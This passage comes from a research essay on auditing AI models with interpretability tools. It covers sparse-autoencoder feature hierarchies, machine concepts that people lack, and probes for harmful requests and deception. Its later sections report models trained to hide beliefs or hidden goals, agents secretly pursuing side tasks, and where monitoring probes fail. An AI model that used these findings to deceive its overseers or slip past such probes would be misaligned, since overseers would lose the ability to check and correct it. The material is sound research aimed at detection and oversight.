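Most of these hierarchies have only two sizable levels, parents and children. The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity is the exception, with an average depth of 5.7 on CLIP, 6.3 on DINOv2 and 4.7 on Gemma-4. Most of its training targets allow more than 64 active features, so silencing a parent probably brings less benefit.

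The hierarchy has less meaningful depth than it first appears to. On CLIP, only about 26 features lie below the fourth level. Children are clearly more specific than their parents at the first step down, but the difference shrinks after that. For around 1,700 of the 3,341 features, the images that activate the feature overlap by more than half with those that activate its closest sibling, so some of the lower levels may consist of near-duplicates.

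Although the TopK SAE has no hierarchy in its design, a third of its features entered the graph, and its links scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity. But when a parent feature was active, its children rarely were, and the strengths of parent and child were inconsistent. The matching-pursuit SAE produced no graph on CLIP, probably because picking one feature makes it unnecessary to pick a similar one.

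The design of the imposed hierarchy guarantees that a child is never active without its parent, but almost none of its links ran from a more general concept to a more specific one. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the images for one child had nothing obvious in common. An overseer who checked only whether parents and children were active together would have rated this hierarchy highly.

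Soft absorption affected every design that produced a graph. The average correlation between parent and child strengths was above zero, but each SAE had many groups in which the parent weakened as its children grew stronger. The Matryoshka designs reduced hard absorption but did not solve soft absorption. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one with inconsistent activations.

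### Does the same hold for text?

All of these results come from images. Even for Gemma-4, Grandien and colleagues gave the model no text and recorded its activations at image patches. They name other kinds of data as a next step, so for now an overseer of a language model has to rely on separate studies that cover only some of the requirements.

The closest counterpart is *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which trained four SAEs together, with 2,048 to 16,384 features, on text activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. It made most features in each larger SAE children of the most similar feature in the next smaller one. An extra loss term pushed each parent's contribution towards the sum of its children's. One tree divided a general feature for time into daily and longer timescales, then divided the daily one into features for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day",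 and for parts of the day.

Luo and colleagues compared joint training with training four SAEs separately and linking them afterwards. With joint training, parents were more often active when their children were, though a child could still be active without its parent. A language model judge also accepted more of the links. On a benchmark for absorption, the largest jointly trained dictionary scored 0.92, against 0.84 for an ordinary SAE (higher is better).

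In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in co-activation when they studied the small language model GPT-2. One feature responded to expressions of time such as "today" and "morning". Co-activation counted a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" as one of its children, because the time feature was weakly active on those words. Another feature had no clear meaning but was active on 20% of all words, so it qualified as the parent of a great many others.

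To fix this, they add a second condition. They train a probe to detect when the child is active, and treat the probe's direction as the true direction of the child's concept. The parent's and child's vectors must both point towards it. "Republican" fails this test as a child of the time feature. Grandien and colleagues' graphs could contain similar errors, because their formula weights each image by how strongly the child is active and ignores how strongly the parent is. Their pruning removes features with hundreds of children, but it would not catch a false link like the one to "Republican".

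The imposed hierarchy also looks better on text. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* reports that its SAE learned meaningful hierarchies from Gemma 2-2B, including a parent for marriage with children for divorce and engagement. The parent also responded to the Hindi and Serbian words for a wedding. That SAE was trained on a billion activations, while the one on CLIP was trained on a few million at most. The difference may come from the extra data or from the kind of evidence, since a hierarchy with a few good examples can still contain many meaningless children.

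### Angels among birds, billiards among swimming pools

The nested-sparsity SAE on CLIP produced two groupings of the kind an overseer hopes to find. One tree contains types of bird, divides chickens into roosters, hens and eggs, and also includes angels. The other puts swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under a parent called "pool", although no ordinary taxonomy would group billiards with the other two.

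Grandien and colleagues suggest that angels join the birds because of their wings and feathers. If so, the parent may represent feathered wings, an ordinary visual category that includes angels, and only its name may be unusual. Automatic naming commonly picks the word whose CLIP text embedding is closest to the feature's vector, and such names can be poor. In another tree, a parent that responded mainly to birds against an open sky received the name "asheville". The overseer can check by looking at what else activates the parent. If feathered costumes do but aeroplanes and butterflies do not, "birds" is the wrong label.

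Grandien and colleagues suggest that CLIP itself may place billiards close to swimming pools because it learned to match images with English captions, and English uses "pool" for both. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so if it places billiard tables far from swimming pools, the captions are the likely cause of CLIP's placement. A version of CLIP trained on French captions would be an even better test, since French has unrelated words for the two.

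The SAE could also have created either group by merging concepts that the model represents separately. The overseer can test this without a dictionary by checking whether CLIP's embeddings of billiard tables lie closer to those of swimming pools than to those of table tennis. The overseer can also retrain the SAE with a different random seed, since a grouping that then disappears is weak evidence about the model.

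Billiards is the better candidate of the two for a real mismatch, because the shared word "pool" explains why the model would connect it with swimming pools. The mismatch is still mild, since CLIP has separate features for the two kinds of pool further down the tree and so evidently distinguishes them. But an overseer who used the parent feature to search for swimming pools would also find billiard tables.

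### One model, many dictionaries

Repeating the training matters because the same activations can yield different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. The larger SAE is sparser, but it has no feature for "blue". A hierarchy built from it could not put blue squares and blue circles under a common parent, even if the model represents their colour in the same way.

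To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues moved features between SAEs of different sizes, trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Some features from a larger SAE made a smaller one more accurate by adding information it lacked. Others made it less accurate because they repeated information it already contained. They also trained a second SAE on the feature vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The parts it found resembled the features of smaller dictionaries, but accounted for only 55% of the variation in the vectors.

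An overseer could place "Einstein" under scientists, Germans or words starting with E, depending on which features the dictionary contains. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible concepts, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

Even at a fixed size, an SAE's features depend on its random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. The features also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. An SAE trained on 5 million activations reconstructed the model's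 activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's features. With 50 million activations, 29% did. Accurate reconstruction therefore gives little assurance that another run would find the same concepts.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared in either almost every run or almost none. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing the activations and often represented phrases or broader meanings, while the unstable ones tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run,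 which suggests that each SAE had divided a real region differently.

An overseer can therefore build the hierarchy only from features that recur. The links need the same check. Grandien and colleagues found that the number of features and the depth of their graphs barely changed across three seeds, but two graphs can have the same size and depth and still group different things.

The output of one SAE is therefore not enough to establish "the model's ontology". It is one way to divide the model's activations, and it depends on the dictionary size, sparsity penalty and seed as well as on the model. If angels appear under the same parent in most dictionaries from a varied set, the overseer has reason to attribute the grouping to the model. Showing that a concept is missing is harder. A dictionary may lack a feature for "tree" because the model lacks the concept, or because features for oak,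 maple and pine have absorbed it. Before reporting a mismatch, the overseer should look for "tree" in the activations themselves, for instance with a probe.

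## Finding concepts that the human taxonomy lacks

A model may rely on a concept for which people have no category, word or labelled examples. This is harder for an overseer than the reverse case, in which the model has no feature for a human concept such as "tree". Comparing the model's hierarchy with WordNet will show the unfamiliar concept as an odd grouping at best, and nobody can train a probe for it without labels.

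### Teachable and alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the problem with two sets: C_M, the concepts a machine understands, and C_H, the concepts a person understands. The difficult concepts are those in C_M but not in C_H, written C_M \ C_H. People could learn some of these with effort and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest alien concepts, because nobody could effectively translate them into human terms.

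Researchers don't yet know how many of a model's concepts are alien to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose two versions of a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to a model's behaviour, given enough time, concise explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak version is that they can understand most of it. The idea resembles universality in computing, where any universal computer can simulate any other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability research depends on the weak version, but they don't argue that either version is true.

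*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, September 2026) takes the possibility of alien concepts more seriously. Its first argument is about counting. A property of a model's internal state is any subset of the possible states. If there are infinitely many states, there are more subsets than finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description. A real network has finitely many states, but it still has an enormous number of properties. Ten on/off units, for example, have 1,024 states and therefore 2^1024 properties, and specifying an arbitrary one can take a list of 1,024 yes-or-no entries.

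Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that a model uses almost none of these properties. The counting argument is weaker still because any distinction a trained model does draw has a finite description, made up of the model's weights and a rule for reading off the result. People may not understand that description, but we can't determine whether they would from the counting argument.

Their second argument is better. Researchers mostly find familiar concepts inside models, but those are mostly what they look for. Even an SAE feature usually counts as a success only if someone can name it. The shortage of known alien concepts is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare. It isn't evidence that they are common either, and all of the paper's examples are hypothetical.

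Pierucci and colleagues propose studying a candidate concept before anyone can interpret it. Researchers would have to find the same internal structure repeatedly, show that changing it has consistent effects, and find that descriptions of it stay vague or unstable. An overseer could then monitor the structure under an arbitrary label. But an unstable description may mean that nobody has found the right one yet, or that the SAE has divided the activations arbitrarily.

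### Concept frustration

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing concepts through their effects on known ones. In its example, a person who believes the Earth is flat navigates by two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. Moving along the surface towards one pole means moving away from the other, but diving into the ocean brings the person closer to both. The two distances seem to behave inconsistently because the person lacks the concept of depth.

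To find such cases, Parisini and colleagues train three small networks on the same activations:

- A concept bottleneck model estimates each known concept as q · a, where a is the activation and q is a vector learned from human labels. It then answers a yes-or-no question, the task, from those estimates alone.
- An SAE supplies unlabelled directions d, any of which might stand for a missing concept.
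- An ordinary classifier performs the task directly from the activations, which shows which directions matter for it.

Let p be the classifier's probability of "yes" for an activation, and let g be the gradient of its log-odds, which records how much the log-odds change when each number in the activation changes slightly. The task-weighted inner product of two vectors is

⟨q, d⟩ = qᵀ F d, where F is the average of p(1 − p) g gᵀ.

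The average covers activations where the classifier is unsure (p between 0.2 and 0.8). Multiplying this out gives the average of p(1 − p)(q · g)(d · g). The result is positive if steps along q and d tend to push the answer the same way, and directions that don't affect the answer contribute nothing to it. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors, measured in the same way, gives a similarity S between −1 and 1.

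Two known concepts q₁ and q₂ and an unlabelled direction d are frustrated when

sign S(q₁, q₂) ≠ sign [S(q₁, d) · S(q₂, d)].

If both distances oppose depth, we would expect them to agree with each other. If they oppose each other instead, the triplet is frustrated. The term comes from physics, where three magnets can be coupled so that no arrangement satisfies all three couplings. Three vectors can all point partly away from one another, as arrows at 120 degrees do, so the signs conflict only with what someone would infer from them.

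### A triplet with numbers

Suppose that an activation has three numbers, which record the north-south position, the depth and the brightness of a satellite signal. Let the vectors be

- distance to the North Pole: q₁ = (2, −1, 2)
- distance to the South Pole: q₂ = (−2, −1, 2)
- depth: d = (0, 1, 0)

Both distance vectors also include brightness, which is irrelevant to the task. Suppose the classifier gives p = 0.5 for two activations, with gradients (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). Then p(1 − p) = 0.25, and F is a diagonal matrix with entries 2, 2 and 0. Under F, the inner product of the two distance vectors is 2 × (−4) + 2 × 1 = −6. Each has a squared length of 2 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 10, so their similarity is −0.6.

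| | Task-weighted | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| S(north, south) | −0.60 | 0.11 |
| S(north, depth) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| S(south, depth) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| S(north, depth) · S(south, depth) | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Frustrated? | Yes | No |

The Euclidean column uses the ordinary cosine, which counts brightness as much as the other numbers. The shared brightness makes the two distances look similar and hides the conflict.

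The frustration score of a pair is the size of the product in the fourth row (0.20 here), taken for the frustrated direction in the SAE's dictionary that makes it largest. If no direction is frustrated, the score is 0. The score cannot exceed 0.5, although Parisini and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1. Two known vectors that point away from each other cannot both lie close to d, because the squares of their similarities to d add up to at most 1.

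### What the simulations detected

Parisini and colleagues simulated a round world and a flat one, 50 times each. The task was to decide whether a treasure lay within a fixed distance of a given point. The known concepts were the distances to the two poles, and depth had no labels. In the flat world, depth was independent of both distances, so there should have been no frustration.

The task-weighted score averaged 0.198 in the round world and 0.126 in the flat one, a significant difference (p = 0.0054, though a table in the paper gives 0.0059). Euclidean similarity did not distinguish the two worlds (p = 0.118). The flat world's score is far from zero, probably because the score takes the most frustrated of 60 SAE features and some will score high by chance. An overseer would therefore need a baseline to interpret a single score. Parisini and colleagues also chose the range of p from 0.2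 to 0.8 because it separated these two worlds best, although the round world scored higher with every range they tried.

There is a more serious problem with the round world. At a fixed depth the two distances are perfectly opposed, but the simulation draws depths evenly from the surface to the centre. Let ρ be the distance from the centre and θ the angle from the North Pole. The distances to the poles are then ρθ and ρ(π − θ), and for points sampled as the paper describes their covariance is

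2/3 − π²/16 ≈ 0.05.

This is a correlation of about +0.14. Both distances fall with depth, so the three signs are consistent after all. Sampling only the outer half of the radius would have produced the intended pattern. The score distinguished the two worlds, but it may have done so because of some other difference between them, such as the shape of the region around the treasure.

A second set of simulations controlled the signs directly. In 600 artificial data sets, the unlabelled concepts were independent of the known ones, reinforced the relations among them or opposed those relations:

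| Unlabelled concepts | Bottleneck model's accuracy | Ordinary classifier's accuracy | Frustration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78.3% | 93.5% | 0.016 |
| Reinforcing | 71.8% | 93.6% | 0.028 |
| Opposing | 69.9% | 93.6% | 0.037 |

Opposing concepts gave the highest score and did the most damage to the bottleneck model. But reinforcing concepts also raised the score, so a high score doesn't prove that the concepts conflict.

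It is also unclear what the score measures in these data. If g points the same way for every activation, every similarity is exactly 1 or −1 and no triplet can be frustrated. The task here was a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise, so an ideal classifier's gradient would point the same way everywhere and its score would be zero. The scores in the table must therefore come from differences between the trained classifier and the ideal one.

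### Adding the missing concept

Parisini and colleagues then ran tests on real data by hiding a concept and putting it back. The language task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, using the activations of the language model DeBERTa. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which were inversely correlated. The hidden concept was sentiment intensity, which rose with both. The vision task was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs, using CLIP. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the hidden concept was a solid wing pattern.

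When the researchers trained a new bottleneck model with the hidden concept included, the frustration between the two original concepts fell from 0.045 to 0.005 for sarcasm and from 0.068 to 0.006 for birds. The SAE stayed the same, so the vectors for the original concepts must have changed. An overseer who adds a concept to a taxonomy may therefore also change what a probe for an existing concept measures.

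The evidence is thin, though. Both results have p = 0.0488, calculated from ten cross-validation rounds that share most of their training data. The bottleneck models' accuracy rose from 73% to 81% and from 64% to 76%, but neither gain was statistically significant. People already had names for sentiment intensity and wing patterns, so the experiments test whether the score responds to a gap in a list of concepts, which is easier than finding a concept that nobody has.

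The method also needs a defined task with labelled answers, so an overseer who only suspects that a model's concepts differ from human ones cannot use it. The answers must be correct, which is difficult when the model has information that its overseer lacks. The known concepts must be linear functions of the activations, and the missing concept must be among the SAE's features and conflict with the known ones. In the simulations with independent concepts, the frustration score was at its lowest even though the bottleneck model was about 15 points less accurate than the ordinary classifier. That accuracy gap is a simpler sign that something is missing, but it does not identify a direction for the overseer to examine.

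### Inventing a word

Once an overseer has found a suspicious direction, they need to work out what it means and name it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt and colleagues argue that the name should often be a new word, because a familiar one encourages people to assume they already know the concept. For example, they would give the concept behind the "sentiment neuron" that researchers found in a language model a separate name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment. New words can also combine with old ones, as "house" and "boat" do in "houseboat".

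One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary language could express any machine concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but they think such descriptions would be too cumbersome to use. This is a good argument for giving a concept a short name once someone understands it, but naming an alien concept doesn't make it comprehensible.

They also turn the idea into a method by adding a new word to a model's vocabulary and training only its embedding on examples of the concept. To capture one of Gemma's own concepts, they had it score several of its answers to each question, then trained a word for "good" on the contrast between the best and worst answers. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as extremely "good" in this sense, and 3.2 to those requested as extremely "not good". Requests for "not good" answers often produced refusals,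 which Gemma tends to score low, even though the training never used "not". A person can learn something about Gemma's standards from this, but the difference in scores is modest.

### Asking a model what its new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, took this further by asking the model to explain its new words. They trained a word for each of seven kinds of answer on Gemma-3-4B, then asked the model for synonyms and asked it a series of open questions. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the replies into a long description. To check an explanation, the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with it and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. In the results below, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

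| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The long descriptions do well on the whole, which is encouraging because the training examples never described the concepts. But a description can pass this test and still mislead a reader. The one for wrong answers scored 127%, yet it contains requests for things like a random word or a random string of characters, so a reader would expect gibberish rather than incorrect answers.

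Some of the synonyms make little sense to people. In an earlier, informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. These words are a small example of ontology mismatch, since the models connect "lack" with brevity much more strongly than people do.

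Other odd synonyms may be remnants of the word the training started from. The training has to start from the embedding of an existing word, which was "single" for four of the seven concepts. The synonyms for frequent use of "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" itself, and those for flattery included "unique". An overseer could repeat the training from several unrelated words and keep only the synonyms that recur.

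As in the frustration experiments, people had chosen all seven concepts in advance. A further experiment came closer to a machine's own concept by training a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples. The word therefore captured something that is hard to convey by example, but the experiment did not test whether a person could learn it.

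In these experiments, Gemma could take the new words as input but not generate them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) removes that limit by also training an output vector for the word. A model could then generate the word, for instance to label new cases for an overseer.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that it still developed many concepts that human players use (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then looked for concepts that human players lack (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

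They first compared AlphaZero's activations on its own games with those on grandmasters' games. In two late layers, its own games spread over more independent directions, which suggested that these layers might contain something new. The search then had four steps:

1. Take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with lines it considered and rejected. Find a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, for which v · z is higher along the preferred line, where z is the activation at each position. No human labels are involved.
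2. Collect other positions where the preferred line fits the same vector.
3. Show these examples to another AI system that doesn't know the concept, and keep the vector only if the system improves faster at such positions. Random vectors brought no improvement.
4. Keep only the vectors that contain information present in AlphaZero's games and absent from human ones.

In one of the resulting puzzles, most players would capture a pawn with a rook to press the attack on a weakened king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the idea as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but they warn that any label oversimplifies it. They therefore taught the concepts through examples rather than names.

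Four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied AlphaZero's solutions. Afterwards they chose its moves more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. With only four players, it is hard to tell whether they learned particular concepts or got used to AlphaZero's style. Many of the concepts also combined familiar ideas, though in ways that break the usual rules of good play, so they may have been fairly close to what grandmasters already knew.

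The study shows that C_M \ C_H contains some teachable concepts, at least for the best human players. It cannot show how many alien concepts there are, because the third step discards any concept that another AI system fails to learn. Chess also has a clear measure of good play and centuries of recorded human knowledge to compare against, which most audits lack.

The measure of success carries over more easily. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether a person has learned a machine's concept by asking them to predict whether it applies to new examples. An overseer could take this test on a frustrated direction from an SAE by studying some inputs that activate it, then predicting its activity on other inputs. A good score would show that the overseer can recognise the concept, even if every name for it is poor. A bad score would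 be harder to interpret, since the concept might be alien, the examples badly chosen, or the direction an artefact of that SAE.

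## Using the hierarchy to build and test probes for an audit

Most audits start from a concept that people can already name, such as deception or weapons chemistry. A probe for such a concept can score well on examples from one source and still have learned something else. A probe for weapons chemistry, for example, may detect a broader concept, such as chemistry in general, or a narrower one, such as nerve agents. It may also detect something that accompanied the concept in the training data, such as questions that begin with "How do I make". An auditor can use the hierarchy to choose further examples that would tell these cases apart.

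### Four tests

Suppose that "weapons chemistry" is a child of "chemistry". Its siblings include "pharmaceutical chemistry" and "agricultural chemistry", and its own children include "nerve agents", "explosives" and "incendiaries". That is enough for four tests:

| Test | What the auditor does | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Siblings | Measures false alarms on medicines and pesticides | The probe detects all chemistry |
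| Held-out child | Trains without any incendiaries, then counts how many the probe catches | The probe knows only the listed children |
| Implication | Counts alarms on which a separate chemistry probe does not fire | The probe responds to something outside chemistry |
| Intervention | Removes the step from "chemistry" to "weapons chemistry" from the activations | The model does not use what the probe detects |

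No single test is enough. The implication rule misses a false alarm on a pesticide question, because pesticides are chemistry. It catches a false alarm on a question about killing a frozen computer program, which no list of siblings would contain. A broken implication can also come from an error in the parent probe, for instance if the chemistry probe relies on an SAE feature affected by absorption.

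*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) uses a strict form of the implication rule for question answering, in which a model gets credit only if it correctly answers a question and every version that replaces the concept with a more general one. An auditor could score a set of probes the same way, counting an input as correct only if the probes for the concept and all its ancestors are right.

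For the intervention, the auditor subtracts the difference between the child's and the parent's vectors. The model should then still treat the request as chemistry, but no longer as related to weapons. Sakata and colleagues found that such edits can fail even when placement is accurate, so the other three tests can't replace this one.

Researchers outside auditing already take negatives from taxonomies. In *Global and Local Entailment Learning for Natural World Imagery* (2025), the negative for a species comes from a neighbouring branch that shares all its higher ranks. But concepts chosen for their similarity can be harder negatives than taxonomic neighbours. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) asked vision-language models whether a picture showed some other concept. Accuracy was only slightly lower for concepts from the same taxonomic category than for random ones, and it was lowest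 for concepts chosen for their similarity.

This is a reason to take siblings from the model's recovered hierarchy as well as from a human one. In the garden example, an auditor would get the strawberry as a negative example for "tree" only from the model's own hierarchy.

### What siblings do to precision

An invented example shows how much the choice of test cases can matter. A model receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are about weapons chemistry, 5,000 are about its siblings and 94,900 are unrelated:

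| Kind of request | Number | Share that sets off the probe | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons chemistry | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Siblings | 5,000 | 10% | 500 |
| Unrelated | 94,900 | 0.1% | 95 |

The probe's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 95 / 690, or about 14%. An auditor who tested the probe only on unrelated negatives would have expected a false alarm rate of 0.1% on all 99,900 harmless requests, which gives about 100 false alarms and a precision of 95 / 195, or about 49%.

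If training on siblings cut their false alarm rate to 1% without losing any targets, precision would rise to 40%. Using the implication rule as a filter would help much less. Suppose that, among requests that set off the weapons probe, the chemistry probe fires on 98% of targets and siblings but only 1% of unrelated requests. The filter would remove nearly all the unrelated false alarms, but precision would reach only 16% because 490 sibling false alarms would remain.

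Google DeepMind's probes for detecting cyberattack requests show a similar gap in practice. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them on "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a past breach worked. Security experts curated the single-message questions without using a taxonomy. The selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of short unrelated prompts, 6.7% of the single-message hard negatives and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked to classify the requests, also wrongly flagged 14% of the single-message hard negatives and 20% of the multi-turn conversations. Every probe in the main comparison had trained on hard negatives, so the comparison does not show how much this training helped.

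Unrelated requests can cause more false alarms than siblings do, even at a much lower rate. In the invented traffic, a false alarm rate of 6.7% on siblings gives 335 false alarms, while a rate of 0.7% on unrelated requests gives 664. An auditor therefore needs to estimate the mix of traffic before deciding which negatives to collect. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this when choosing their alarm threshold by weighting false alarms on unrelated prompts 25 times as heavily as those on look-alikes.

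AUROC can hide all of this because it averages over every threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases at a threshold with 2% false alarms on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at 1%. A threshold can also become outdated when the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless updates to a model shifted a fixed probe's false alarm rate while its AUROC barely changed. Re-estimating the false alarm rate on a trusted set of benign prompts caught most of the damaging updates. An auditor could keep a set of sibling cases for the same purpose.

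Siblings are also easier to collect than targets, which may be rare. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) found that on spam and honesty tasks with one to ten positive examples, adding many negatives generally worked better than balancing the two classes. The paper did not compare different kinds of negatives.

### Probes for harmful requests

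A probe can be both too broad and too narrow. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions or questions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same data sets. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well, which suggests the task did not require understanding harm.

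They then rewrote the harmful requests to make them harmless while keeping the structure, so a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the rewrites correctly. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions to remove the typical phrasing, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of safe prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process.

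In the same study, probes trained on one collection of harmful requests had poor coverage of another, HarmBench. They caught at most 31% of its requests, and in one case none. These results reflect the training data as much as the models. The harmless examples came from general-purpose data sets, so the probes could do well in training by learning only the typical form of a harmful request. Sibling negatives should remove that shortcut, but Wang and colleagues did not retrain their probes to test this.

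In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) mainly tested how well probes generalize to benchmarks they were not trained on. Their 13 benchmarks covered jailbreaks, injected instructions and ordinary chat. Appending an instruction that asked the model to classify the request improved detection by up to about four points of AUROC. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was 3.8 points with the labels "malicious" and "benign", and 3.6 with the meaningless labels "A" and "B". They therefore do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

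Leaving out a whole benchmark changes the style of the requests as well as their content. With a hierarchy, the auditor can instead leave out one child concept, such as incendiaries, from every benchmark. A drop in detection is then more likely to come from the missing concept.

### Does "deception" have children?

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) came closest to building hierarchy-based probes for an audit. They took 16 types of deception, including white lies, concealment, forgery and bluffing, from a human taxonomy. For each type, they wrote two prompts, one telling Gemma 2 9B to be honest and the other telling it to deceive in that way, and trained a probe to identify from the activations which prompt the model had received.

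Across ten test sets, a generic deception probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe reached 0.721, and the best taxonomy probe for each test set averaged 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. They also generated data for each type in the taxonomy, which allows a fairer test. On that data, the matching probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 types and ranked among the top three for 8, compared with 3 expected by chance.

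The model does not seem to divide deception into the same 16 types. When Natarajan and colleagues grouped the probes by how similarly they scored the same responses, the 16 types fell into four clusters. One contained evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, and another contained only counterfeiting. If an auditor used "forgery" as a hard negative for "white lie", the probe would have to separate two types that these probes score in much the same way. This mismatch between the taxonomy and the probes could come from the prompts as well as from the model.

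In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared three possible children of deception as training data for probes: fabrication, omission and exaggeration. No type was best for all four test sets, and a mixture of the three was not the best for any. On a test set of models that falsely denied knowing hazardous facts, a probe trained on lies had an AUROC of about 0.13, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the false denials. A new probe trained on that test set reached about 0.95, so the information was available, but in a different direction. If the children of a concept point in opposite directions, a single parent probe will miss some of them and the implication rule will fail.

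In a larger study, *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got a more hopeful result. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, whereas Moustafa and colleagues used 1,000 supplementary examples. They also narrowed the target from deception to "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. More data improved detection of agents that secretly pursued a side task. Every dataset size included all 28 kinds, so this comparison shows the value of more examples but gives little evidence about the value of more variety. The strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on these agents, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' visible actions.

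Much of their training data contains hard negatives. After an honest or a dishonest answer, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" and the model replies yes or no. The same "yes" can be a lie in one transcript and true in another, so the probe can't succeed by recognising the word. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes in a similar way on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though only one had it. A probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

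Earlier probes did badly on models trained to hide a belief or behaviour. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 such models and checked their reasoning for signs that they held the belief. One model knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. They also asked it whether it knew the user's age or hair colour, which it truthfully denied. These control questions work like siblings, since only the subject of the denial differs. Three detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models told to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models (0.5 is chance).

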